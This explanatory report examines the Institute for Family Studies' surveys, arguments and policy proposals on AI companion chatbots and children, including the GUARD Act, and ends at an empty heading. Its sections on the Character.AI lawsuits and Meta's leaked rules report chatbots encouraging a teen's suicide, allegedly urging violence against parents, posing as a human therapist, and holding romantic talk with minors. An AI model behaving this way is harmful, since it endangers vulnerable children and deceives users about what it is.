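# The Institute for Family Studies on AI Chatbots and Children

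## What is the Institute for Family Studies, and how did it come to write about chatbots?

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) is an American non-profit think tank in Charlottesville, Virginia, that studies marriage, fertility, parenting and the welfare of children. Since November 2024 it has also published surveys, essays and policy briefs on companion chatbots, which are AI programs that people use as a simulated friend, partner or confidant. IFS wants the law to keep children away from them. It reached that position through earlier campaigns over pornography sites and social media. Its first research on AI companions was about adults' love lives.

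Companies offer companion chatbots to keep users company and general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, for many tasks. On Character.AI, a companion service, users design their own characters to talk to. One of these, a simulated therapist called Psychologist, had received more than 95 million messages by 2024. But general-purpose chatbots can also act as companions. *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, by the IFS researchers Wang and Toscano (2024), cites an analysis of one million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual role-play was the second most common use, after creative writing. Daily Citizen, a news site run by the Christian group Focus on the Family, quotes a lawsuit alleging that a boy came to believe ChatGPT cared about him more than his own family did. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (2025) opens with Meta's chatbots, which the company's internal rules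 had allowed to have "romantic or sensual" exchanges. An age limit that applies only to products built as companions would therefore miss ChatGPT, while one that applies to every chatbot that can act as a companion would also cover chatbots children use for homework.

### The institute and its authors

InfluenceWatch's entry *Institute for Family Studies (IFS)* calls the institute a "right-of-center think tank". The institute began in 2009 as the Ridge Foundation and took its present name in 2013. Its first president was Brad Wilcox, a sociologist at the University of Virginia. It is small, with revenue of $1.37 million in 2023, about three times the figure for 2014. The conservative Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation gave it between $50,000 and $150,000 a year from 2013 to 2024. InfluenceWatch also notes that left-of-center groups have attacked the institute, mostly for promoting heterosexual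 marriage.

IFS describes its own studies as objective and respected across the ideological spectrum. Its mission page, *Something Has Gone Wrong With The Family*, lists four programmes. One promotes marriage, another promotes higher birth rates, and a third promotes the "success sequence", the advice to finish school, find work and marry before having children. The fourth, the Family First Technology Initiative, handles AI. An older page, *Our Mission*, says that roughly one in two American children grow up outside an intact, married family, and calls this a leading threat to the country's future. IFS brings that concern to its technology work, asking how a product affects family life as well as whether it is safe.

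Michael Toscano directs the technology programme and was previously the institute's executive director. Jared Hayden, a policy analyst, focuses on children's online safety, including chatbots and AI in schools. He previously worked at the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank, and wrote for Breakpoint, a Christian commentary series. Wendy Wang, the director of research, came from the Pew Research Center. Grant Bailey, a research fellow, has worked with Toscano on opinion polls about AI policy. Daniel Cochrane, who also came from Heritage, covers AI and data governance, and his complaint differs somewhat from Toscano's. In an interview for the IFS site, *5 Questions With Family Studies*, Cochrane blamed commercial surveillance. He said companies use personal data to find a user's weak points, and that the "illusion of 'companionship'" is one way to keep the user coming back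 and providing more data.

### From pornography sites to AI companions

Toscano dates the institute's interest in technology to 2019. In *Putting Family First in Technology*, an IFS interview, he recalls an event in Richmond, Virginia, where several dozen mothers told him and Wilcox that their children's "electronic addiction" was the biggest threat to their families. The institute's first major publication on the subject was *Protecting Teens From Big Tech*, an August 2022 brief published jointly with the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a Washington think tank. Of its four authors, only Wilcox belonged to IFS. The institute's press release (2022) lists the others as Clare Morell of EPPC, Adam Candeub of the Center for Renewing America and the psychologist Jean Twenge of San Diego State University.

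The four advised states to act without waiting for Congress. They wanted pornography sites and social media platforms to verify ages independently, since a child can type in any birth date. Nobody under 18 should be able to open an online account without a parent's consent, they argued, and parents should have full access to the account. Platforms should shut minors out overnight. Parents should be able to sue over any breach for damages fixed in advance, so that they need not prove the size of the injury. A "bonus" proposal would ban social media for everyone under 18. They based the consent rule on contract law, arguing that a user who accepts terms of service makes a contract, and that because states regulate contracts, a state can require a parent's signature without regulating speech. They also objected that federal children's privacy law holds a platform responsible only for users it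 actually knows are under 13. They wanted the law to cover those the platform should know are under 13 as well.

IFS's most prominent claim about its influence is a quotation on its *Family First Technology Initiative* page, credited to Bloomberg: "Its social media recommendations have been adopted in at least nine states". The original sentence, in Bloomberg Law's *Teen Online Curbs Give Family Values Groups Some Unlikely Wins* (2024), refers to "iterations of" the recommendations. IFS left out those two words, which matter because the laws vary a good deal. A year earlier, in *Protecting Kids Online*, Candeub, Morell and Toscano (2023) had counted four states (Utah, Arkansas, Louisiana and Texas) and warned that some of the laws were weaker than others and some were full of exemptions.

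Some of the laws that passed are also not in force. The same Bloomberg Law article reported that federal judges had paused age-based restrictions in six states, and that Utah had replaced its 2023 laws before they took effect, with versions meant to hold up better in court. IFS and three allied groups had written to Utah's legislators to oppose the replacement. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Holding Social Media Accountable*, says that enforcement of the state's Minor Protection in Social Media Act is stayed. An independent count by the legislative tracker MultiState (2025) found that eight states, not including Utah or Texas, had enacted account bans or parental-consent rules for minors. Nine is therefore a plausible count of the states that at some point passed something resembling the 2022 ideas, but not of the states where those ideas are in force.

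It is harder to tell how much credit IFS deserves for the laws. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, told Bloomberg that Wilcox and IFS "offered valuable input", but that the legislation also drew on the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and other researchers. Toscano's larger figure of "several dozen laws" includes laws on pornography sites, app stores and devices, and Toscano claims only a contribution to them. Daily Citizen's *Pornography Age Verification Laws* says that most bills follow a template from IFS and EPPC, typically covering sites where a third or more of the material is adult content. But the passage on pornography sites in the 2022 brief has no one-third threshold, and Louisiana passed the first such law that same year, according to the ABA Journal, so at least part of the template came from somewhere else. IFS has elsewhere described the bills more modestly, as modelled on its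 work "with a few degrees of separation", which fits the evidence better.

The campaign also won in court on pornography. In 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages. Wilcox and several other scholars had filed a brief supporting the law.

AI entered the programme's general platform in January 2025, when the religious journal *First Things* published *A Future for the Family* (Toscano, Morell and colleagues, 2025), a statement of ten principles for conservative technology policy. The institute's announcement, *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025), aimed the principles at the two wings of President Trump's coalition, the family conservatives and the "tech right". *A Future for the Family* says that the market has failed to produce technology that supports families, and that law should correct this. Its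 third principle names "AI sexual companions" in a list with deepfakes, violent pornography and sex robots. The fourth, on childhood, deals with smartphones, social media and screens in class, but does not mention chatbots.

At this stage IFS treated AI companions as a problem of sexuality and marriage, and children's screens as a separate problem. But the statement already contains the reasoning that would later join them. Toscano and colleagues see danger wherever technology stops supplementing human goods and "threatens to become a substitute for them", and a simulated friend for a lonely child fits that description as well as a simulated girlfriend does. IFS built on the statement in a brief to the White House that March. In May 2025 Toscano and Wilcox signed a "National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety", which called for parental transparency, independent safety audits and product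 liability, which makes companies legally responsible for harm from their dangerous products.

### What the two surveys measured

IFS had begun collecting data before any of this. Between 20 May and 7 June 2024, the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,384 people for Wang and Toscano's study and matched them down to a sample of 2,000 US adults, half aged 18 to 27 and half aged 28 to 39. YouGov weighted the sample to resemble the US population of those ages.

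The finding in the study's title, that one in four young adults "believe AI partners could replace real-life romance", rests on one question. YouGov asked to what extent respondents believed that AI girlfriends or boyfriends, as robots or as virtual entities, "have the potential to replace real-life romantic relationships". The four answers ran from "not at all likely" to "very likely", with no "not sure" option. The 25% evidently combines "somewhat likely" with "very likely", since Wang and Toscano describe the other 75% as seeing no viable replacement. The question also did not specify whose relationships AI might replace, so a person could answer "somewhat likely" while thinking of a few isolated strangers and disliking the idea.

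On their own lives the same people were far more wary.

| Question | Open to it, or already has one | Against it or not comfortable | Mixed feelings or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI friend (all respondents) | 11% | 57% | 32% |
| An AI romantic partner (only those neither married nor cohabiting) | 7% | 71% | 22% |

Even the middle column needs some care. One of the answers it contains reads "I am not comfortable with the idea and prefer human relationships", and plenty of people who prefer human relationships may have no strong objection to a chatbot. At the other end, 1% of the sample said that they already had an AI friend. That is about 20 people. Wang and Toscano write that the figure "marks the beginning of a profound change", but a single survey has no earlier point to measure change from. (They may have been right about the direction. A later study by IFS and the Wheatley Institute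 at Brigham Young University, which Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes, surveyed 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30 and found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly chatted with an AI romantic companion. The age range and the question differ too much for a direct comparison.)

The strongest pattern in the 2024 data concerned pornography. Among people who watched it daily, 35% thought AI could replace real-life romance, compared with 20% of those who rarely watched it, and 21% were open to an AI friend, compared with 8%. In their conclusion, Wang and Toscano describe daily viewers as people "with a pornography addiction", although they report only how often people watched. Views also differed by income. More than 80% of unpartnered respondents with incomes of $100,000 or more rejected an AI partner, compared with 64% of those with incomes below $40,000.

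In February 2025 IFS returned to the same answers. *Young Adults From Intact Families Are Less Comfortable With AI Relationships* divides the respondents by whether their parents were married when they were 16. Of those from such "intact" families, 61% were against AI friendships, compared with 52% of the rest. On AI romance, again only among the unpartnered, the figures were 75% and 66%. IFS had expected that people from intact families would also be the least open to AI relationships, but it reports that this "did not bear out". Openness was very low in both groups and had no meaningful link with family structure. The groups differed in how many people said no outright and how many said they were unsure.

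IFS suggests that children of married parents grow used to "concrete presence" and so resist synthetic romance later. That could be true, but the survey cannot test it. The analysis compares raw percentages without adjusting for income, education or religion, and the 2024 study had already found that richer and better-educated respondents were more likely to reject an AI partner. If married parents also tend to raise children who earn more and study longer, a nine-point gap could appear even if the marriage itself had no effect. Isolating the effect of the marriage would require comparing people with similar incomes and schooling but different family backgrounds.

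Neither study is evidence of harm to children, because every respondent was an adult and YouGov asked for their opinions of AI relationships, not how using a chatbot had affected them. Later IFS writing still relies on the figures. *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don't Have to Accept Them*, a post on the IFS site, cites the 23% of Gen Z adults who saw a potential for replacement. It asks what follows if they "are correct that we are heading toward" such a future, though those respondents had not predicted one.

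### Whose views appear on the IFS site

Much of the chatbot material on the institute's website is not the institute's own work. Briefs and posts by Toscano, Hayden, Wang, Bailey and Cochrane can fairly count as its position, but guest essays cannot. The topic page *App Accountability* lists a guest essay, "AI Chatbots for Kids: A New Imaginary Friend or Foe?", among staff posts, and readers have to check the byline to tell them apart. Joint publications fall somewhere in between. The PDF of the 2022 brief names both think tanks but describes its conclusions as "those of the authors alone".

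The easiest texts to misread are those under "In the News", where IFS prints the opening of another outlet's article followed by the word "Continues...". Some of these articles get the institute's research wrong. IFS listed eWeek's *25% of Young Adults Think AI Could Replace Human Romance* (2024), which reported that one in four said AI could "very likely" replace human partners, although that figure also includes people who answered "somewhat likely". In March 2025 IFS listed a Breakpoint commentary by Stonestreet and Morris, *Kids From Strong Families Less Likely to Fall in Love with Robots*. It concluded that less family stability "equals more openness" to AI relationships, but IFS had looked for that link and not found it. The "kids" in the headline were adults as old as 39.

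Other people's research has also been misattributed to IFS. In October 2025 IFS reposted a press story about a survey in which almost a third of Americans reported an "intimate or romantic relationship" with a chatbot. The story attributes the figure to "a new study" and does not mention IFS. Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site, later credited a figure of nearly 28% for such relationships to "a landmark 2025 study by the Institute for Family Studies", apparently because of the repost.

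## What harm does it say chatbots do, and how does it use the Character.AI and Meta cases?

IFS's own surveys measured what adults think of AI relationships, so the institute has to base its claim that chatbots hurt children on other material. It uses an argument about how children develop, which guest author Emily Harrison and the institute's own Michael Toscano make in different ways, and two news stories: the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user in Florida and the leak of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. Both stories raise serious questions about how companies treated young users, but they don't show how often children come to harm, and writers on the IFS site sometimes overstate what is known about them.

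### Two arguments about how children grow

Harrison writes and speaks on digital media and the family, and is a fellow of the Colson Center, the Christian organisation that produces Breakpoint. Her guest essay, *AI Chatbots for Kids*, begins with her childhood game of being her doll's mother, which could contain only what she had imagined, seen at home or found in picture books. A chatbot brings in material from outside the child's world. Harrison argues that children up to pre-adolescence are still learning to tell fact from fiction, and many already use tablets to talk to real friends and relatives. Talking to a chatbot works the same way on the screen. Warning children about strangers then fails, because they think of the chatbot as a friend.

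Harrison next worries about what a chatbot might tell a child. Companies keep their training data secret, so parents cannot know what a chatbot learned from, and one that looks like a cartoon character may not keep to the cartoon's subjects. She adds that chatbots typically learn from "real-time chats", so one user's words may eventually reach someone else's child. This is imprecise, because a chatbot does not usually learn from each chat as it happens, though a company may store conversations and train a later version on them. Her examples of bad output are stronger evidence. The National Eating Disorder Association withdrew a chatbot that had given dieting tips to people with eating disorders, and a bot on Character.AI claimed to be a trained human therapist.

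Harrison also thinks that parents underrate the loss of privacy. Children use chatbots as a diary or a therapist, and they can't take back what they have typed. She fears that what they disclose could hurt their college or job applications years later, though she gives no example of this happening. She accepts that parents and children can use chatbots together for internet research and schoolwork. For entertainment, she says the risks are "too great for casual, individual use to be tolerated", and parents should teach children and teenagers to stay away.

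That advice covers everyone under 18, but the point about fact and fiction applies mainly to small children, since most 16-year-olds know that a chatbot is a program. Harrison cites no study of children mistaking a chatbot for a person. Among the youngest users of generative AI, those aged five to eight, she reports that only 10% had held a conversation with a chatbot, so the share of all children that age must be lower.

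Toscano's argument fits teenagers better. In *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family*, a May 2026 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, he discussed why "infinite patience", in the words of the episode notes, can harm children's growth. Human friends get bored, take offence and want their own turn to talk, and children learn to compromise by dealing with them. An AI companion with infinite patience gives them no such practice. This argument applies the fear of substitution in *A Future for the Family* to childhood. In *AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China*, a guest essay for IFS, Brad Littlejohn, who co-wrote that statement, and Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance similarly predict that children who depend on AI will lose their ability to communicate, control their emotions and think critically.

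If Toscano is right, better filters would not solve the problem, because a chatbot that never said anything false, sexual or dangerous could still do the damage, and a more agreeable one might do more of it. His claim is the hardest to check, because stunted growth would take years to show and teenagers have not had these products for long. The court cases concern much more immediate harm.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI

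Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, died by suicide on 28 February 2024, after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) names the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google as defendants. Google had hired both men in August 2024 and licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

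The suit centres on product liability. Garcia's lawyers argued that Character.AI had designed its chatbots to pass for human, that this made the product defective for minors, and that the company had failed to warn families. They said the company could have made the product safer by stopping its chatbots from saying "I", removing the dots that suggest someone typing, cutting the "um" and "uh" that imitate thought, and keeping sexual material from users under 18. They also tried to show that the company controlled what the characters said, even though users create them. In one test they instructed a character never to kiss anyone, and it "kissed" the tester after a few exchanges. Control matters because Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect a company's own content.

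ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the chatbot asked Sewell to "come home" to it in the messages closest to his death. He asked what would happen if he could do so right now, and it answered, "Please do, my sweet king." These messages don't mention death. In an earlier exchange, which ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes from the lawsuit's screenshots, the chatbot asked Sewell whether he had been considering suicide. When he gave a reason for hesitating, it replied, "That's not a good reason not to go through with it."

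Neither the public nor his mother has seen all the messages. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed further statements from her son's last minutes, but that she could not read them because the company claimed them as trade secrets. Harrison had worried about strangers learning a child's confidences, whereas here a company withheld them from the child's mother.

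A Texas family also sued. *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says their claims include that a chatbot encouraged a child to kill his parents after they limited his screen time. Axios' *AI companions* (2026) adds that the mother blames sexually explicit messages for her son's self-harm. She testified under the name Jane Doe at the same hearing as Garcia. In her statement, she told senators that her son had needed psychiatric hospital care and was living in a residential treatment centre under constant monitoring (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Her account is direct evidence of how ill he became, but not of how much of his illness the chatbot caused.

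In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's case to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish what had happened to Sewell. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to pursue Google, both for supplying a component of the product and for knowingly assisting its maker.

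The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because a chatbot's output is speech. Character.AI said the amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center, but she found that the company could invoke its users' right to receive it. She left open whether the law protects a chatbot's words and whether the users' right could later defeat the claims. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called her analysis of the First Amendment question "cursory".

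In November 2025, before any trial, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours a day and then ended their open-ended chats. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes forums full of young users grieving the loss of the only "person" who listened to them. These posts aren't a random sample, but they show that some teenagers had become as attached as IFS fears. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and those of several other families, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

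### How IFS tells the Setzer case

IFS does not appear to have published its own essay devoted to Sewell Setzer or to Meta's rules. Its writers mention both in pieces on broader subjects, usually in a sentence or two, and the site reposts other outlets' stories about Garcia. Because the mentions are so short, their meaning depends largely on the verb.

Toscano and Hayden (2025) wrote in *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a brief they sent to the White House that March, that Sewell "was encouraged by a Character.AI chatbot to take his own life". They stated this as fact before the judge had ruled on anything, though the title of the *New York Times* article they cite is a question, "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide". Still, the earlier exchange about suicide makes "encouraged" a fair reading of what the chatbot wrote. The messages don't prove that he would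 have lived without them, and Toscano and Hayden do not quite claim that.

Toscano went further in *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, an essay with Ken Burchfiel that reports a poll on AI policy. They write that Sewell "was seduced by an A.I. chatbot" and took his own life to be with it forever, presenting the boy's motive as fact. In the same passage, they write that ChatGPT "conspired with" Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents had sued OpenAI over his death. Both claims were allegations that no court had tested.

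IFS and conservatives are not the only ones to use such wording. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* says a Character.AI chatbot "convinced the boy to kill himself", a stronger claim than the IFS brief makes. *Issues in Science and Technology* was more careful and wrote of "ongoing allegations".

Toscano and Hayden made a clearer mistake about the institute's own research in the lines after the one on Sewell. They told the White House that children who grow up without married biological parents are "especially at risk", and gave as evidence that young adults from such homes are "much more likely to be open to AI friendships and romantic partners". The February 2025 study behind that claim, which both men co-wrote, looked for that link among adults and did not find it.

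### What Meta's rules allowed

The Meta case involves less guesswork about the company's intentions, because its staff had written rules for how far chatbots could flirt with children. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document that permitted Meta's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*. The 200-page document was titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the news story *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*, it paired sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable answers and gave the reasoning for each. A chatbot could tell a child that he or she was attractive but, Reuters reported, could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

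Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company was revising the document and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on them inconsistently, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*. Meta removed the romantic permissions but left some other passages that Reuters had asked about unchanged. It declined to release the new version, so outsiders could not read what had replaced the permissions.

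The dispute resumed in January 2026, when Reuters reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had "blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors". Stone replied that a document in the story contradicted the headline, because it recorded Zuckerberg's belief that companions should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with young people. Daring Fireball's *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026) reproduces the reply. A bar on explicit talk would still allow romantic talk, which the leaked rules had permitted.

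Toscano and Burchfiel describe the leak accurately. They write that Meta "officially approved of its generative A.I. acting romantically with minors", and they quote the rule on attractiveness, though they leave out that Meta had withdrawn the permission. Littlejohn and Hiner write that companies like Meta "were offering sexual chatbot banter for young children". This goes beyond the document, which allowed romantic and sensual replies but prohibited the more sexual ones for the youngest. Their claim is partly supported by other outlets, which had already reported sexually suggestive exchanges between Meta's chatbots and minors. The rulebook is evidence of what Meta tolerated, but finding out how many children had such conversations, or how the conversations affected them, would require data on the children.

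### How many teenagers use companions, and how many come to harm

Most available data is about chatbot use. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) draws on a survey of the same age group from September and October 2025.

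| What teenagers had done | Share of all teenagers asked | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Used an AI companion at least once | 72% | Common Sense Media |
| Used one at least a few times a month | 52% | Common Sense Media |
| Used one for social interaction or relationships | 33% | Common Sense Media |
| Used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% | Pew Research Center |
| Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% | Pew Research Center |

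Littlejohn and Hiner rely on a figure like the one in the second row when they write that "more than half of teens" admit to using companions regularly, and they call companions a much more powerful drug than social media. The number is right, but "regularly" can mean three or four times a month. The survey also defined companions broadly. According to The Christian Post's *72 percent of teens are using AI companions as advocates raise concern*, the definition could include ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them for personal conversation. The lower rows are closer to what worries IFS. The gap between 33% and 12% is partly due to differences in the questions, since Common Sense Media's social category includes role-play and conversation practice as well as friendship, romance and emotional support.

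Teenagers most often said they used companions for entertainment or out of curiosity, according to a presentation by Robb, the head of research at Common Sense Media. Fewer said that companions are always available, do not judge them and are easier to talk to than real people, which is close to what Toscano means by infinite patience. Some also said that a companion helped them practise social skills, which counts against Toscano's argument if that practice carries over to other people.

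Two findings from the survey come closer to showing harm. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports that one in three users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, and one in three had taken an important or serious matter to a companion instead of a person. Neither figure measures how many users were harmed, since an unpleasant reply may do no lasting damage and some of those who confided in a chatbot might otherwise have told nobody.

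Common Sense Media recommends that no one under 18 use AI companions, based on its tests of Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, which easily produced sexual material and dangerous advice. Such tests support IFS on the harm a product can do to a child at its worst, but they don't measure how often that harm occurs.

Measuring how often companion chatbots harm teenagers would take studies that follow teenagers over time and compare users with otherwise similar non-users. Lonely or depressed teenagers may be the most likely to seek out a chatbot, so users in a single survey could look less healthy even if chatbots had no effect on them. In a September 2025 letter to Meta, Senator Markey (2025) noted that researchers had had little time to study chatbots' effects on young people. He had asked Meta in 2023 whether it had done any studies of its own, and the company ignored the question. The Virginia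 Division of Legislative Services (2026) wrote that research and journalism had "begun surfacing" cases of delusion, emotional dependence and suicide, especially after prolonged use. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry already advises parents, in *AI Chatbots* (2026), that companions "are not safe tools for children" and that teenagers with anxiety or depression may be especially vulnerable.

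Even without a rate of harm, a handful of cases is enough to justify requiring a chatbot to refuse to flirt with a child and to direct a suicidal child to human help. Garcia herself compared this to seat belts and unsafe toys. But a ban on companions for all minors would also affect teenagers who use them for fun or to rehearse a difficult conversation and come to no harm. To justify a ban, IFS would need to know roughly how many of the 52% are getting hurt, or argue that the worst outcomes are bad enough to outweigh everyone else's use.

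## What age limits and liability rules does it want, and would they work?

IFS writers have backed two different limits. In March 2025 Michael Toscano and Jared Hayden asked the White House to keep romantic and sexual AI companions off the American market, for adults as well as children. In May 2026 Hayden praised the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would bar companion chatbots only for people under 18 and would make companies check ages.

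### What IFS asked the White House for

Toscano and Hayden made five recommendations: a presidential council on technology and the family, regular assessments of how AI affects families, family experts on the government's AI research committees, help for workers who lose jobs to automation, and protection of minors from AI. Under the fifth, the administration would work with Congress and federal agencies to monitor AI-assisted plagiarism and crime. It would also protect minors from AI-generated sexual images of children and from chatbots marketed as "friends" or "romantic partners". Agencies would report on harms to minors every year.

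Although this recommendation is headed "Protect Minors", part of it applies to everyone. Toscano and Hayden call sexual and romantic companions predatory and write that they "should not be permitted to come to market in the United States". They want this ban because they fear that the despair they see in the 2024 IFS survey will lower marriage and birth rates. A survey of opinions is a weak basis for taking a product away from adults, and the brief doesn't define a romantic companion or propose a penalty for selling one.

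### What the GUARD Act would do

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with several colleagues. Some of the figures they cited in support of it were imprecise. In a release from his office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), Hawley said that more than 70% of American children were using "these AI products". Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". Hawley's figure is close to the share of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey who had tried an AI companion at least once, and Murphy's is about double the share who had used one socially.

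The original bill was very broad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned that its definition of a companion would easily include ChatGPT. Brad Littlejohn and Sam Hiner, who support the bill, also wrote in a guest essay for the Institute for Family Studies that the ban would cover ChatGPT "in its current form". The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill before approving it on 30 April 2026, but raised the fines.

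| | As introduced, October 2025 | As approved in committee, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| What counts as a companion | A chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like answers and encourages or simulates emotional interaction | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also meets one of two further tests |
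| Maximum fine | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |

Under the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), a chatbot meets the first of those further tests if it shows persistent affection for the user or engages with the user's emotional disclosures. It meets the second if it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. A simulated boyfriend on Character.AI clearly qualifies. ChatGPT is harder to classify, because a sympathetic reply to a teenager who tells it about a break-up might count as engaging with an emotional disclosure. The bill exempts chatbots that can only discuss a narrow subject.

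AI companion companies would have to freeze every existing account on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, and unfreeze it only once the user proved they were an adult. New users would have to prove this when they signed up, and companies would have to repeat the check periodically. A typed birth date would not be enough. Acceptable proof would include government ID, bank or credit card records, or an age recorded by an app store or a phone's operating system, provided that record came from verified ID. Companies would have to shut out anyone the check identified as a minor, even if their parents approved.

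Some duties would apply to all chatbots, not only companions. Companies would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that the user is talking to an AI. They would also have to remind users regularly that the chatbot does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. Chatbots would not be allowed to pose as licensed professionals, as the "therapist" on Character.AI had done.

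The bill also creates two crimes, which again cover every kind of chatbot. One is offering the public a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or erotic descriptions of it. The other is offering one that urges or pushes minors to commit suicide, harm themselves or be violent. Prosecutors would have to show that the company knew its chatbot did this or recklessly disregarded the fact. The penalty is a fine of up to $250,000 per offence, with no prison term.

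The US Attorney General could sue companies that broke the age rules and seek fines. State attorneys general could sue only for a court order to stop the violation. EFF says both federal and state officials could enforce the higher fines, but this is wrong about the states. Parents would get no new right to sue, although IFS and its partners had wanted one in their 2022 social media brief. In 2025, Toscano and Wilcox had also called for product liability for AI. A family like Sewell Setzer's would still have to rely on other laws, mostly state laws.

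The committee approved the bill 22 to 0. Hawley told Fox News that it had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", and he demanded an immediate vote of the full Senate (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*). The education news site K-12 Dive reported that a companion bill is before the House. The Senate bill went onto the calendar on 11 May 2026, and the tracking site wtfvote.us lists no later action on its *GUARD Act* page. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four rival child-safety proposals in August, setting up a conflict with a package the House had already passed. In September John Barrasso, the Senate's majority whip, said he saw no AI measure close to a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

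### Why Hayden wants age checks first

In the political magazine Compact, Hayden argued that laws protecting children online fail unless they settle the knowledge standard, which is what a company must know about a user's age to be held liable. If a company is liable only for users it knows to be children, it is legally safer if it doesn't find out how old its users are.

His main example is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. Hayden writes that companies are responsible only if they have "actual knowledge" of a child's age, and that this effectively means having seen a birth certificate or other government document. That overstates the problem, because a child who types in her real age gives the company actual knowledge without any document, and COPPA also covers services directed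 to children, whatever the operator knows about a particular user. Hayden's criticism is stronger for general-audience services, where a child can usually get in by lying about her age.

Hayden objects that two state laws from 2025 have the same weakness, since neither explains how a company would know who is a minor. California's SB 243, as he quotes it, requires "reasonable measures" to stop companion chatbots from giving or soliciting sexual content where users are "known to be minors". New Hampshire's HB 143 makes a company liable for endangering a child if its product encourages sexually explicit conduct, self-harm, illegal drug use, violence or other crimes. Hayden also writes that these laws specify no standard of knowledge, but SB 243's "known to be minors" is a standard, and it gives companies a reason to ask as little as possible about users' ages.

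Suppose a 15-year-old signs up for a companion service and gives his age as 19. Under SB 243, on Hayden's reading, the company can treat him as an adult, and the protection against sexual content does not apply. If he later mentions his tenth-grade homework, his parents' lawyers could argue that the company then knew he was a minor, and the company could reply that many adults role-play as students. Under the GUARD Act, the company would have to ask for proof of his age, and he could not open an account without it.

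A minor might still pass the age check by borrowing an older brother's driving licence. The bill's ban applies when the check "determines that an individual is a minor", so a company that ran a reasonable check and got the wrong answer would have a good defence. The bill requires no age check for general-purpose chatbots that don't count as companions, so a minor could use one by claiming to be 19. If that chatbot then encouraged them to hurt themselves, prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that its product did this to minors. Hayden says that the bill "solves the knowledge standard issue". It does so for companions, provided the checks work, but companies that run other chatbots could still dispute what they knew.

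Hayden also overstates the case when he writes that without a required way of knowing a user's age, "liability claims cannot get off the ground". Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI went forward without an age-verification law, because product liability law can hold a maker responsible for harm to children it should have expected to use its product. Hayden's argument is strongest against statutes that protect only users the company knows are minors.

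### Would the ban survive in court?

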